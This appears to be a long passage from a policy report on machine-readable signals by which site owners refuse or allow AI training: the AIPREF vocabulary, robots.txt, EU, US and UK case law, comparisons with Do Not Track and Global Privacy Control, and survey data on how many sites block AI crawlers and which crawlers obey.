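Suppose a photographer uploads a picture to a photo-sharing site. The site's robots.txt allows training, but the picture's metadata disallows it. An AI company that reads both would treat training as disallowed under AIPREF's combining rule. This seems right, since the photographer knows more about her picture than the platform does.

A company that reads only robots.txt will miss the refusal in the photographer's metadata. She may also have accepted terms of use that let the platform license her pictures. The platform can then sell them to an AI company under a contract that would probably take precedence over the metadata, so her refusal would stop only companies that crawl the site.

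The reverse case is worse for the author. A poet who writes in a small language publishes on a blogging platform and would like AI models to learn from her poems, but the platform refuses training for the whole site. Badii and colleagues describe this situation, in which the administrator controls robots.txt and may not let individual creators express their preferences. Even if the poet attaches a permission to her own page, the platform's refusal overrides it. Signing the permission would not help, because the combining rule gives an author no more weight than a platform.

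The poet could republish the poems on her own site with "train-ai=y" and hope that companies treat the copies separately. She could also license them directly to an AI company if she still holds the rights, but few companies will negotiate with one poet. The combining rule therefore protects authors who want to refuse but does little for those who want to be included. This is defensible as long as an unwanted use does more harm than a missed one. That is probably true for most commercial photographs, but much less clear for texts in a language that has few of them.

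Platforms could avoid most conflicts with their authors' preferences by asking each author whether AI systems may train on their work. They would leave training out of robots.txt and send the author's answer as a header with each page. A photographer who refuses would have "train-ai=n" on their pages, and a poet who agrees would have "train-ai=y". If an author never answers, the platform could send no training preference, which would leave that author's preference unknown.

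## What legal force a preference has

Suppose the platform sends "train-ai=n" with the photographer's picture, and an AI company reads it correctly but trains on the picture anyway. The AIPREF vocabulary gives her no remedy. Keller and Thomson write that their draft does not "ensure that preferences are followed" or cover legal or contractual mechanisms that might oblige a company to follow them. They also warn that preferences "are not a security mechanism". Whether she has any other legal recourse depends on where the company copied the picture, for what purpose, and whether it had a contract with her.

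The legal force of a robots.txt rule depends on the applicable law and any contract between the parties. If a magazine disallows GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, the rule is at least a request. In the EU it may also be a rights reservation, which removes a copyright exception that OpenAI would otherwise rely on. The rule becomes a contract term if OpenAI has promised in a contract with the magazine to follow robots.txt. If a court regarded the rule as an access barrier, like a password, bypassing it could be unlawful even where the copying was lawful.

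Some owners try to claim several of these effects at once. In September 2025, Cloudflare introduced comments for its customers' robots.txt files stating that crawlers accept the content signals "as a condition of accessing this website" and that every restriction is a reservation of rights under EU copyright law. The reservation is easy to make and may well work. The condition is more doubtful, because a crawler has to fetch the file before it can read it, and then skips the comments. American courts usually ask whether a user had notice of a site's terms and did something to accept them. Federal copyright law can also pre-empt a contract claim. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected on that ground a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. A licence that both sides have signed at least avoids the problem of notice.

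### The reservation in EU copyright law

To train a model on an essay, a company has to copy it, and copying normally requires the rightsholder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, for any purpose. Under Article 4(3), this second exception does not apply if rightsholders have "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online.

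A reservation removes the copyright exception that would have let the company copy the essay without a licence. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms that developers of general-purpose AI models then need a licence. The reservation changes nothing if the company didn't need the exception, either because the essay is out of copyright or because the company already has a licence.

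The directive's rule fits the AIPREF format imperfectly, because anyone can make an AIPREF statement but only a rightsholder can reserve rights. A refusal that a hosting company switches on by default is a hard case, since the directive requires the rightsholder to have reserved the use expressly. The owner has a good argument if they ticked a box for the refusal, but a much weaker one if they never saw the setting, and an AI company that wants to train on the page would probably point this out.

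The scope also differs. Text and data mining includes nearly any automated analysis that produces information, while "train-ai=n" refuses only the training of generative models. If a court reads the statement literally, the magazine has reserved only that use, and a company could still train a medical classifier on its essays under Article 4. TDMRep's reservation covers all text and data mining. Keller argued in 2025 that copyright holders in the EU could not use the vocabulary unless it included a term as broad as the directive's. He was probably too pessimistic about owners who object only to generative AI.

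### Two Hamburg rulings on plain language

The directive does not define "machine-readable". Its preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples, and terms and conditions are usually written in ordinary sentences. Two German courts have disagreed about whether such sentences are machine-readable.

Robert Kneschke, a Berlin photographer, offered a picture through a stock agency whose website prohibited automated downloading and scraping. In 2021 LAION, a nonprofit association, downloaded the agency's copy while building a dataset for training AI models. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the dataset contains over 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Kneschke sued to stop LAION from using his picture and lost twice.

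The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research, which no reservation can remove. The court did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation, but it indicated that they were. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* reports that the court considered the clause easily explicit enough and thought natural language could be machine-readable. The judges pointed out that developers are expected under the EU's AI Act to find reservations with state-of-the-art technology, which includes software that understands text. They thought it would be inconsistent to let developers build ever better language models under the exception without expecting them to use such models to read a reservation.

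The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, in a ruling less favourable to him than the lower court's (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). It agreed that the research exception protected LAION but held that the general exception did too, because nobody had declared a valid machine-readable reservation. Under the court's test, a declaration is machine-readable if a machine could both perceive and interpret it with the technology of the time. ECIJA's *Germany* (2026) explains that the burden of proof was on Kneschke. He had not shown that software could interpret the agency's clause in 2021.

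The wording of the clause contributed to this result. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* explains that a reservation need not mention text and data mining, as long as it covers mining when interpreted. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the court found that working out whether the clause excluded mining "requires machine text comprehension". The court thought machines in 2021 could not do this kind of interpretation.

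| Question | Regional Court, 2024 | Higher Regional Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research exception cover LAION? | Yes | Yes |
| Were the agency's plain-language terms machine-readable? | Probably | No, on the technology of 2021 |
| Does the general mining exception cover LAION? | Probably not | Yes |

The refusal would have helped Kneschke if it had been in the right form, even though the agency wrote it. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* reports that a reservation by an agency commissioned to exploit a picture in principle benefits the photographer. This helps photographers, who rarely control the sites that show their work. It helps a hosting company's customers less, because the company has not been commissioned to exploit their pictures.

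The appeal ruling protects AI companies less than it first appears to. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion on identical facts from 2025, when language models could extract the meaning of such a clause, and this seems right. The computation needed to read the terms would not be a good excuse either. If a crawler visits a million sites, each with terms of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), reading them all takes 5 billion tokens, whereas developers train their largest models on trillions.

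A better objection to plain language is that AI companies may interpret it differently. The stock agency's clause prohibited automated downloading. Read literally, it would also exclude search engines, which the agency is very unlikely to have wanted. Companies can use language models to infer what the agency meant, but two companies' models may produce different interpretations, and the agency cannot know either in advance. If the Hamburg court's rule on the burden of proof stands, owners who rely on their terms would also have to prove what software could interpret on the day of the copying, while owners who use a standard signal would have much less to prove.

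Standard signals can fail too. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court considered a claim by the publisher DPG Media against HowardsHome, a news monitoring service that scraped its sites. DPG had blocked several AI crawlers by name in robots.txt, but HowardsHome's was not among them, so the court did not accept this as a reservation of rights against the company. A shared vocabulary would have helped DPG because it specifies uses instead of individual crawlers.

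The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice. Until that court rules, an owner in Germany would be unwise to rely on terms and conditions alone. Under the test, a court might also accept a faulty signal as a valid reservation. For example, a program that follows the AIPREF draft must treat `train-ai="n"` as unknown, meaning no stated preference, because of the quotation marks. But a machine can certainly perceive the line, and most programmers would know how to make one interpret it.

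### The AI Act and a list nobody has agreed on

Under the copyright directive, each rightsholder has to find the infringement and sue. The AI Act adds public supervision. Article 53(1)(c) requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

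The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out what such a policy might contain. It is voluntary. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to two things about signals:

- Their crawlers will follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for AI companies and rightsholders.
- They will also comply with other suitable machine-readable protocols, if a standards organisation has adopted them or if a process at EU level has identified them as state of the art and generally agreed.

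Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the code, and that its drafting helped prompt the AIPREF work. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. Both companies must still comply with the AI Act, and the AI Office supervises them too.

The first commitment could give AIPREF considerable force without a change in the law. If the IETF publishes the Content-Usage line as an update to RFC 9309, signatories have in effect already promised to follow it once the IETF shows that it works. The code does not clearly oblige anyone to read Kelley's training token as he intends. The token uses the existing grammar of robots.txt, but a crawler that follows RFC 9309 exactly ignores a group addressed to another name. The companies that have pledged to honour the token did so voluntarily. The token may still be a valid reservation under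 Article 4(3), since it names AI training and any program can read it.

The second commitment depends on a list that does not exist yet. The Commission sought views on possible protocols in a consultation that closed on 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. It planned to hold workshops, reach general agreement and then publish the list. Boniface de Champris reports in *Copyright & AI* that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission then postponed the second. By early September it had looked at seven solutions, and TDMRep and the CAWG statement were getting the most attention. The industry group behind this account, which opposes both, complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. On 19 October Creative Commons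 told the Commission that there was still no agreed standard.

A list would probably settle less than either side expects. It would specify which signals companies' crawlers must support to satisfy the AI Office, but the Commission accepts that the Court of Justice has the final say on what counts as a reservation. A signal missing from the list could still be "appropriate" under the directive, so a photographer who used it could win in court after failing to persuade the Commission.

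The AI Act also makes breaches slightly easier to notice. Companies have to publish a summary of their training content that lists their crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. A large newspaper whose domain is listed can compare the dates with its own robots.txt, but a small magazine's domain will often be left out. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer rightsholders who ask about particular domains.

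Data protection law may give a refusal another kind of weight. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping through robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). Comments on the draft closed on 30 October. Data protection law protects the people whose personal data are on a page, whoever owns the copyright. The magazine's refusal could therefore benefit the forty readers who commented on its essay and have no signal of their own.

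### Chatbot answers before the Court of Justice

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on generative AI, but its first case on the subject is well advanced. Like Company runs Hungarian news portals, and a user asked Google's Gemini to summarise an article from one of them. The company sued Google over the use of its articles in both answers and training, relying on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications.

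Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his non-binding opinion to the court on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles, and in places he presents his views on them as provisional (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He still concluded that the mining exception generally permits training. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, adds the condition that publishers have not opted out. If the court agrees, Article 4(3) becomes the main legal instrument for refusing training in the EU, and the quality of the signal matters a great deal.

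His approach to answers gives signals a much smaller role. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that a chatbot may infringe the publisher's right in two situations: when it accesses the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall, or when its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone remains free to repeat the facts. Like Company's example probably does not meet the second condition, and Gemini had invented parts of its summary, including the dimensions of a dolphin pool.

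Suppose the magazine writes "ai-use=n" and a chatbot fetches the tides essay and restates its facts in new words. Under Szpunar's reasoning, the magazine may have no claim unless a court treats its refusal as a technical barrier. If the magazine writes nothing and the chatbot copies the essay's way of telling the story, the magazine may still have a claim, because Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have implicitly consented. For chatbot answers, whether the magazine states a preference would often make no legal difference.

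Szpunar rejects implied consent partly because of a defect in robots.txt. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) quotes his observation that Google's bots collect pages for both search and chatbots, so blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher who doesn't block them may just be afraid of disappearing from search. Schrepel, a competition scholar, thinks this undermines another part of the opinion, in which Szpunar expects publishers to have a strong bargaining position because they can block chatbots. The two passages are hard to reconcile. A separate signal for AI Use would help, provided that Google had to honour it and could not penalise sites in search results for using it.

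### Robots.txt in an American court

American copyright law has no equivalent of the rights reservation. A company that copies without permission can argue fair use, a defence that depends mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this defence for training on books, each on the facts of his own case. The owner's refusal is not one of the statutory factors, so Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other websites, tried a different legal argument.

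Ziff Davis had disallowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in its robots.txt files and alleged that it kept crawling its sites. It sued OpenAI under section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote the law with things like encrypted DVDs in mind. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a user to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access to the work, as when a user types in a password.

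Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in New York on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. According to the passage in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, a crawler does not have to apply anything to reach the page and can get there simply by "impertinently disregarding the request". Stein also reasoned that ignoring an instruction, even a clear one, is not circumvention, which would have been enough by itself to dismiss the claim.

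Ziff Davis asked to amend its complaint to add allegations about how OpenAI understood robots.txt, what was customary in the industry, and how OpenAI had changed GPTBot's treatment of such files. Stein refused that as well (Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*). The additions did not help because, even if they showed that everybody in the industry understands robots.txt and usually obeys it, the file would still only state a request, as a sign does.

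The ruling is consistent with the robots.txt standard, in which Koster and colleagues wrote that the rules are not a form of access authorization. It comes from one trial judge and does not bind other courts. It concerns only the anti-circumvention law, so OpenAI can still be liable if its copying infringed copyright. Stein also dismissed a state-law claim for unjust enrichment because federal copyright law pre-empts it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025)).

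On this reasoning, "train-ai=n" is an even weaker candidate for an access barrier than Disallow, because a publisher who uses it is not asking crawlers to stay away. The optional parts of RSL look much stronger. A crawler without a licence gets an error message instead of the content, or an encrypted file it cannot read, and a company that forged a token would be applying information without the owner's authority. An American publisher who wants to rely on section 1201 must first put a technical barrier in place.

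### The United Kingdom: no opt-out, and an order to Google

British law has an exception for text and data analysis only for non-commercial research. A company that copies a magazine's essays in the UK to train a commercial model needs a licence, whether or not the magazine has objected. In December 2024 the government proposed something like the EU's system, with a broad exception and a right to opt out. Only 3% of those who answered its online survey supported this option, and the government has since shelved the plan. For now, copyright owners do not need an opt-out signal, and British copyright law gives it no special status.

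Copyright holders may still have trouble enforcing their rights, because companies can train their models elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the argument that the finished model was an infringing copy.

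| Use | If the owner is silent | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU, commercial training | Allowed, given lawful access | Needs a licence |
| EU, scientific research by a research organisation | Allowed, given lawful access | Allowed, given lawful access |
| UK, commercial training | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| US, commercial training | Depends on fair use | Depends on fair use |

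Of these uses, commercial training in the EU is the only one whose legality clearly depends on the signal. AIPREF's "unknown" therefore already has different legal meanings in the UK and France.

Competition law has done more for British publishers. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose rules on its conduct. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews, and out of the training of AI models outside search, while remaining in ordinary search results. It also proposed that Google should credit publishers properly in AI answers. The proposals led to an order, and Google responded by adding an opt-out switch to Search Console, its service for site owners.

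The CMA's rule does not depend on what a preference means in copyright law. Google has to provide the control because it dominates search, and publishers can use it without proving infringement. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking such a rule. But the rule binds only Google, and a setting in a Google account does not affect other companies' crawlers. The European Commission has been investigating similar conduct since December 2025. It sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, due on 28 August. In *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, Stanciuc (2026) thinks the replies may decide whether the control is sufficient.

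### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

There is some evidence from another field about what legal backing does for a signal. Web browsers have had two settings with which people can object to the use of their personal data. Each adds one short line to every request for a page:

```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Browsers began to offer Do Not Track in 2011. In its header, a value of 1 meant the user objected to tracking, and 0 meant the user accepted it. A missing header meant the user's preference was unknown. AIPREF uses the same three values. A W3C working group tried to define what a website should do when it received a 1, but its members could not agree on what tracking was, or on whether advertisers could keep collecting data if they stopped using it to choose ads.

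In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The working group's draft required the signal to reflect the user's choice, and advertisers objected that Microsoft had made the choice instead. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft, wrote a patch for Apache, then the most widely used web server software, that made it discard the header when it came from that browser. In October the main American advertising alliance announced that its members did not have to honour signals sent by default. Microsoft answered, correctly, that people saw the setting when they installed Windows and could change it, but few people read installation screens closely.

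Companies evidently had reasons to ignore Do Not Track besides Microsoft's decision to turn it on by default. The default gave them a respectable reason, but after Microsoft abandoned it in April 2015, advertisers still did not start honouring the signal from users who had plainly chosen it. California had required websites since 2014 to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, and many disclosed that they did not respond to it. The W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in January 2019.

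The second line is Global Privacy Control, which a group of publishers, browser makers and researchers launched in 2020. It has only one value, an objection. Californian privacy law already gave people a right to stop businesses from selling their data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat a signal of this kind as a valid request. Three settlements show how the authorities have used the rule:

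| Year | Company | Payment | What the authorities alleged about the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Sephora, cosmetics retailer | $1.2 million | It did not process objections that customers sent through the browser |
| 2025 | Healthline, health website | $1.55 million | It went on sharing data with advertisers after people had opted out, including by the signal |
| 2025 | Tractor Supply, farm goods retailer | $1.35 million | Its website did not act on opt-out signals |

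All three cases involved other violations too, so the payments were not for ignoring the signal alone. But the cases show that a business can now get into legal trouble for ignoring it, which never happened to an American company over Do Not Track.

Colorado, which also gives the signal legal effect, has addressed the dispute over Internet Explorer, which was about whether a default setting counts as a user's choice. Under its rules, pre-installed software may not send the objection by default, but deliberately installing a browser marketed as protecting privacy counts as choosing to object. An equivalent rule for websites would distinguish an owner who signs up for a service that blocks AI training from one whose hosting company adds a refusal unasked. Such a rule would be fairly easy to write, and it would prevent AI companies from using the advertisers' best excuse for ignoring objections,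 which was that users hadn't chosen to send them.

### Other explanations for the difference

The law is the most obvious difference between the two signals, and probably the most important. But several other things also changed, so comparing the signals is a poor test of the law's effect.

Global Privacy Control could rely from the start on the words "sell" and "share" in a statute, whereas the earlier W3C group had to negotiate the meaning of "tracking" with the companies that did it. Having a ready definition saved a lot of work, as AIPREF's arguments over "search" show. Its effect is hard to separate from that of legal force, though, because the same statute supplied both.

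Complying had also become easier. By 2020 many websites had installed software to manage consent under European and Californian privacy law, and they could connect a new signal to it. In 2012 most would have had to build something. Advertisers also had less to lose from honouring the new signal, because few visitors sent it. Internet Explorer was one of the most popular browsers in the world when Microsoft switched on Do Not Track, whereas Chrome, which most people use today, has had no built-in setting for Global Privacy Control.

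A German case comes closer to changing only the law. LinkedIn had told its users that it did not respond to Do Not Track signals. In 2023 a Berlin court held that the signal could be a valid objection under European data protection law, and that LinkedIn could not tell people it had no effect. This was the same signal that American companies had been ignoring for a decade, with the same dispute over default settings. The judgment shows that an unsuccessful voluntary signal can later acquire legal force without being redesigned, though it does not show that companies changed their behaviour.

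Some businesses have not complied with Global Privacy Control even where the law requires it. In September 2025 the authorities in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that appeared not to honour the signal. The authorities could identify these businesses by visiting their websites with the signal switched on and recording which advertising companies still received data. Nobody can test for AI training this way. Enforcing a legal duty to respect "train-ai=n" would therefore require information from inside the companies, obtained through means such as the training summaries and document requests that the AI Act provides for. With only a header and the threat of fines, the duty would probably work less well than the Californian rule.

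One possible explanation for businesses honouring opt-out signals is that few people have sent them. A California law will test this from January 2027, when browsers must offer a setting that sends such a signal and many more people will be able to object. If businesses still honour the signal when a large share of their visitors send it, the small numbers in the early years were not the reason they cooperated.

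## How often site owners use the signals and crawlers follow them

Anyone can download a site's robots.txt file, so researchers know fairly well how many owners have written rules about AI. It is harder to find out whether the rules match what the owners want, and harder still whether companies follow them. Many of the figures also come from firms with something to sell, such as blocking tools, scraping tools or advice on appearing in chatbot answers.

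### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an early large audit, Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind several widely used training datasets and measured how much of the text came from sites with restrictions. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol that would let sites charge AI agents, they found that hardly any robots.txt rules restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, such rules covered more than 5% of the text in these datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

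Later counts cover other groups of sites. Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) draws on a crawl of more than ten million sites, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses the robots.txt files of the million most visited. Two companies that sell scraping tools, Thunderbit (2026) and HasData (*The AI Crawler Block Index*, 2026), studied smaller sets of popular sites. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), whose company measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, drew a random sample of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. IPTC checks news publishers.

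| Source | Date | Sites | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Almanac | 2025 | More than 10 million | Files that name GPTBot | 4.2% (mobile sites) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million | Refusals of GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Thunderbit | 2026 | Top 10,000 | Refusals of any AI crawler | 20.3% |
| HasData | July 2026 | 10,894 popular and news sites | Refusals of any AI crawler | 15% |
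| Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 569 startups | Refusals of any training crawler | 3.2% |
| IPTC | November 2026 | About 500 news publishers | Refusals of GPTBot | 38.1% |

The shares differ partly because the studies sampled different sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites refused GPTBot, but only 4% of shopping sites. Vaughan points out in Common Crawl's *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) that researchers can learn little from lists of top sites about small businesses, parish councils and personal blogs. Web Almanac's crawl includes many more of these, so its figure of 4.2% is probably the best estimate for the web as a whole.

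Even that figure is too high as a count of refusals by name, because a file can name a crawler without refusing it. Among the startups, 98 files named GPTBot, but only 11 blocked it from any of the six common pages that Mehri and colleagues tested. Startups want to be found, so the gap between naming and blocking is probably narrower on other sites. A site can also refuse GPTBot without naming it, by refusing all crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.0% of the top million sites also blocked Google's search crawler, so some of their 10.6% may not be about AI.

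News sites refuse AI crawlers more often than most sites do, but the size of the difference depends on what counts as a refusal. IPTC counts a refusal only if it covers the whole site, and by that measure about half of its publishers refuse none of the AI crawlers it tracks. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from another scraping company, reports that 64% of newspaper sites name at least one AI crawler in a Disallow rule.

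News outlets with higher ratings for factual reporting are more likely to refuse AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked up ratings for 3,668 outlets and found that 55.4% of those with a high rating refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a low rating. If companies respect these refusals, their training data will include less of the better reporting. In FineWeb, an open dataset of web text, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release, though refusals may not be the only cause.

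### What has changed since 2024

The number of refusals has kept growing. Web Almanac found that 2.7% of mobile sites named GPTBot in 2024 and 4.2% did a year later. The share naming ClaudeBot rose from 1.6% to 3.4% over the same period.

Growth in refusals slowed earlier among the largest sites. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, followed 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. The share refusing at least one AI crawler jumped in late 2023, after OpenAI announced GPTBot, and then rose slowly, reaching 12% to 14% among the very largest sites. Meanwhile, 484 sites removed their rules against GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had licensed content to OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith.

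Some publishers now rely less on asking crawlers to stay away. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports that Reuters and Time block AI crawlers by default and admit only those on an approved list. Surveys of robots.txt can miss such blocks or count them as permission. When Mehri and colleagues requested the startups' robots.txt files, seven servers refused their program's requests, possibly because of a firewall. Under the robots.txt standard, that response means the site has no restrictions, so the researchers had to record all seven as open.

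### Content Signals, TDMRep and other newer schemes

The newer schemes are far behind robots.txt. These are IPTC's figures for news publishers in November 2026:

| Signal | Publishers that use it |
|---|---|
| Robots.txt rule against GPTBot | 38.1% |
| Content Signals | 4.2% (21 sites) |
| TDMRep file | 1.8% (9 sites) |
| ai.txt | 0.6% (3 sites) |
| RSL licence linked from robots.txt | 0.4% (2 sites) |

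The ai.txt file, from the company Spawning AI, states whether AI developers may train on a site's media. TDMRep's small share is understandable because the protocol grew out of EU law, while IPTC's sample is worldwide. Publishers can also put a TDMRep reservation in places other than its file. The "noai" tag is no more widely used, appearing on fewer than 0.2% of the top million sites.

Content Signals appear at about the same rate in quite different samples. Mehri and colleagues found them on 4.6% of startup sites. Cloudflare found them on 4% of 200,000 popular domains in its own scan, which Jesus and Morrison describe in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*. Thunderbit's *How robots.txt Became the Web's Policy Mess* reports them in 271 of 6,638 robots.txt files in May 2026, also about 4%.

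Cloudflare adds the signals to millions of files by default, but that does not seem to explain the startups' use of them. Their files included 26 with a Content-Signal line, but only one with the markers that Cloudflare puts around its own text. The companies may have chosen the signals themselves, or another template may have supplied them. It is doubtful that the signals have much effect either way, since Lumar's *Content Signals*, a page from a company that sells website audits, reports that no crawler operator has committed to honouring them.

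### Files that do not match what owners want

Longpre and colleagues also compared robots.txt with sites' terms of service. By 2024, terms that restricted crawling covered 45% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, about nine times as much as robots.txt fully restricted. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how much robots.txt understates owners' objections, because lawyers usually write the terms while web developers usually edit robots.txt, and a standard clause against automated access may predate concerns about AI. Still, the two conflict at many sites, and a crawler that checks only robots.txt will not detect the conflict.

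Some site owners put legal language in robots.txt itself, though crawlers skip it. Thunderbit found wording about copyright, terms, licensing or permission in 719 of the 6,638 robots.txt files it examined.

Old crawler names are another source of mismatch. Of IPTC's publishers, 30.3% refuse Claude-Web, an older Anthropic crawler that fetched pages when users asked for them, but only 18.3% refuse Claude-User, which does that job now. At least 12% of the publishers therefore refuse the old name but not the new one. A few may have changed their minds about Anthropic, but most have probably not updated the file. Misspelled names are harder to count because surveys look for the correct ones. A site that refuses "GTPBot" is counted as having no rule for GPTBot.

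The Web Almanac found the NoArchive tag on 1.8% of mobile sites. Microsoft has treated this old tag as an AI opt-out, but IPTC leaves it out of its main count of AI refusals because publishers may not have meant it that way.

Permissions can also be misleading. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but not its competitors', and attribute this to licensing agreements. The file shows an unconditional Allow, although the permission depends on a contract.

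Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review* suggests that many publishers who refuse AI search crawlers do so by mistake, because they can't tell them from training crawlers. Known Agents has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it sells a service that keeps robots.txt files up to date. Publishers that lose readers to AI answers also have a good reason to refuse search crawlers. Many publishers do seem to know the difference, since IPTC found that 38.1% refuse OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and only 20.0% refuse its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. At least 18% therefore refuse GPTBot but not OAI-SearchBot, which is reportedly the preference site owners want most.

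Liu and colleagues estimated that the program used in an earlier large study, since corrected, misinterpreted about 10% of robots.txt files. Because even specialists made this mistake with a format that dates from 1994, some crawlers probably make it too.

### Artists who cannot edit the file

Site owners can use robots.txt to refuse crawlers only if they know the file exists and can change it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would be likely to use it, even though 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, and many participants already used software to protect their pictures from AI, so artists in general may know and care less.

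Thirty-eight participants had their own website and already knew about robots.txt, but 27 of them had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

The researchers then looked up the websites of 1,182 members of two American artists' associations. The four most common hosting services treated robots.txt differently:

| Hosting service | Share of artists | What the artist could do | Sites that refused an AI crawler |
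|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | Switch on a refusal of AI crawlers | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | Nothing | None |
| Wix (paid) | 9.3% | Edit the file | None |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | Refuse search engines only | None |

The design of a hosting service evidently matters a lot to whether its customers' sites refuse AI crawlers. Squarespace's customers only had to turn on a setting, and 17% did. Wix's paying customers could write their own rules, but none had refused an AI crawler. Carbonmade, a smaller service, refused AI crawlers for all its customers and gave them no way to change the robots.txt file.

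These results weaken any argument that the absence of an opt-out signal shows consent. Almost all the artists in the survey wanted a way to keep AI crawlers out, yet most sites like theirs have no signal that objects to crawling. A new vocabulary won't help them unless hosting services offer it as a setting that artists can find and understand.

### Experiments on whether crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues also set up websites of their own, with rules against AI crawlers, and recorded which crawlers came and what they fetched. The results for the crawlers they could name were better than the artists expected:

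| Purpose of the crawler | Obeyed | Did not obey | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Meta-ExternalAgent | Bytespider (ByteDance) | AI2Bot, Diffbot and others |
| Search | Amazonbot, Applebot | None | OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot, YouBot |
| Fetching pages for a user | ChatGPT-User | See below | Meta-ExternalFetcher |

The crawlers in the last column did not visit the test sites. Google-Extended isn't in the table because it has no crawler of its own, so no test of this kind can show whether Google respects it. Liu and colleagues also tested AI apps that fetch pages for their users and found that most ignored robots.txt, although ChatGPT-User obeyed it.

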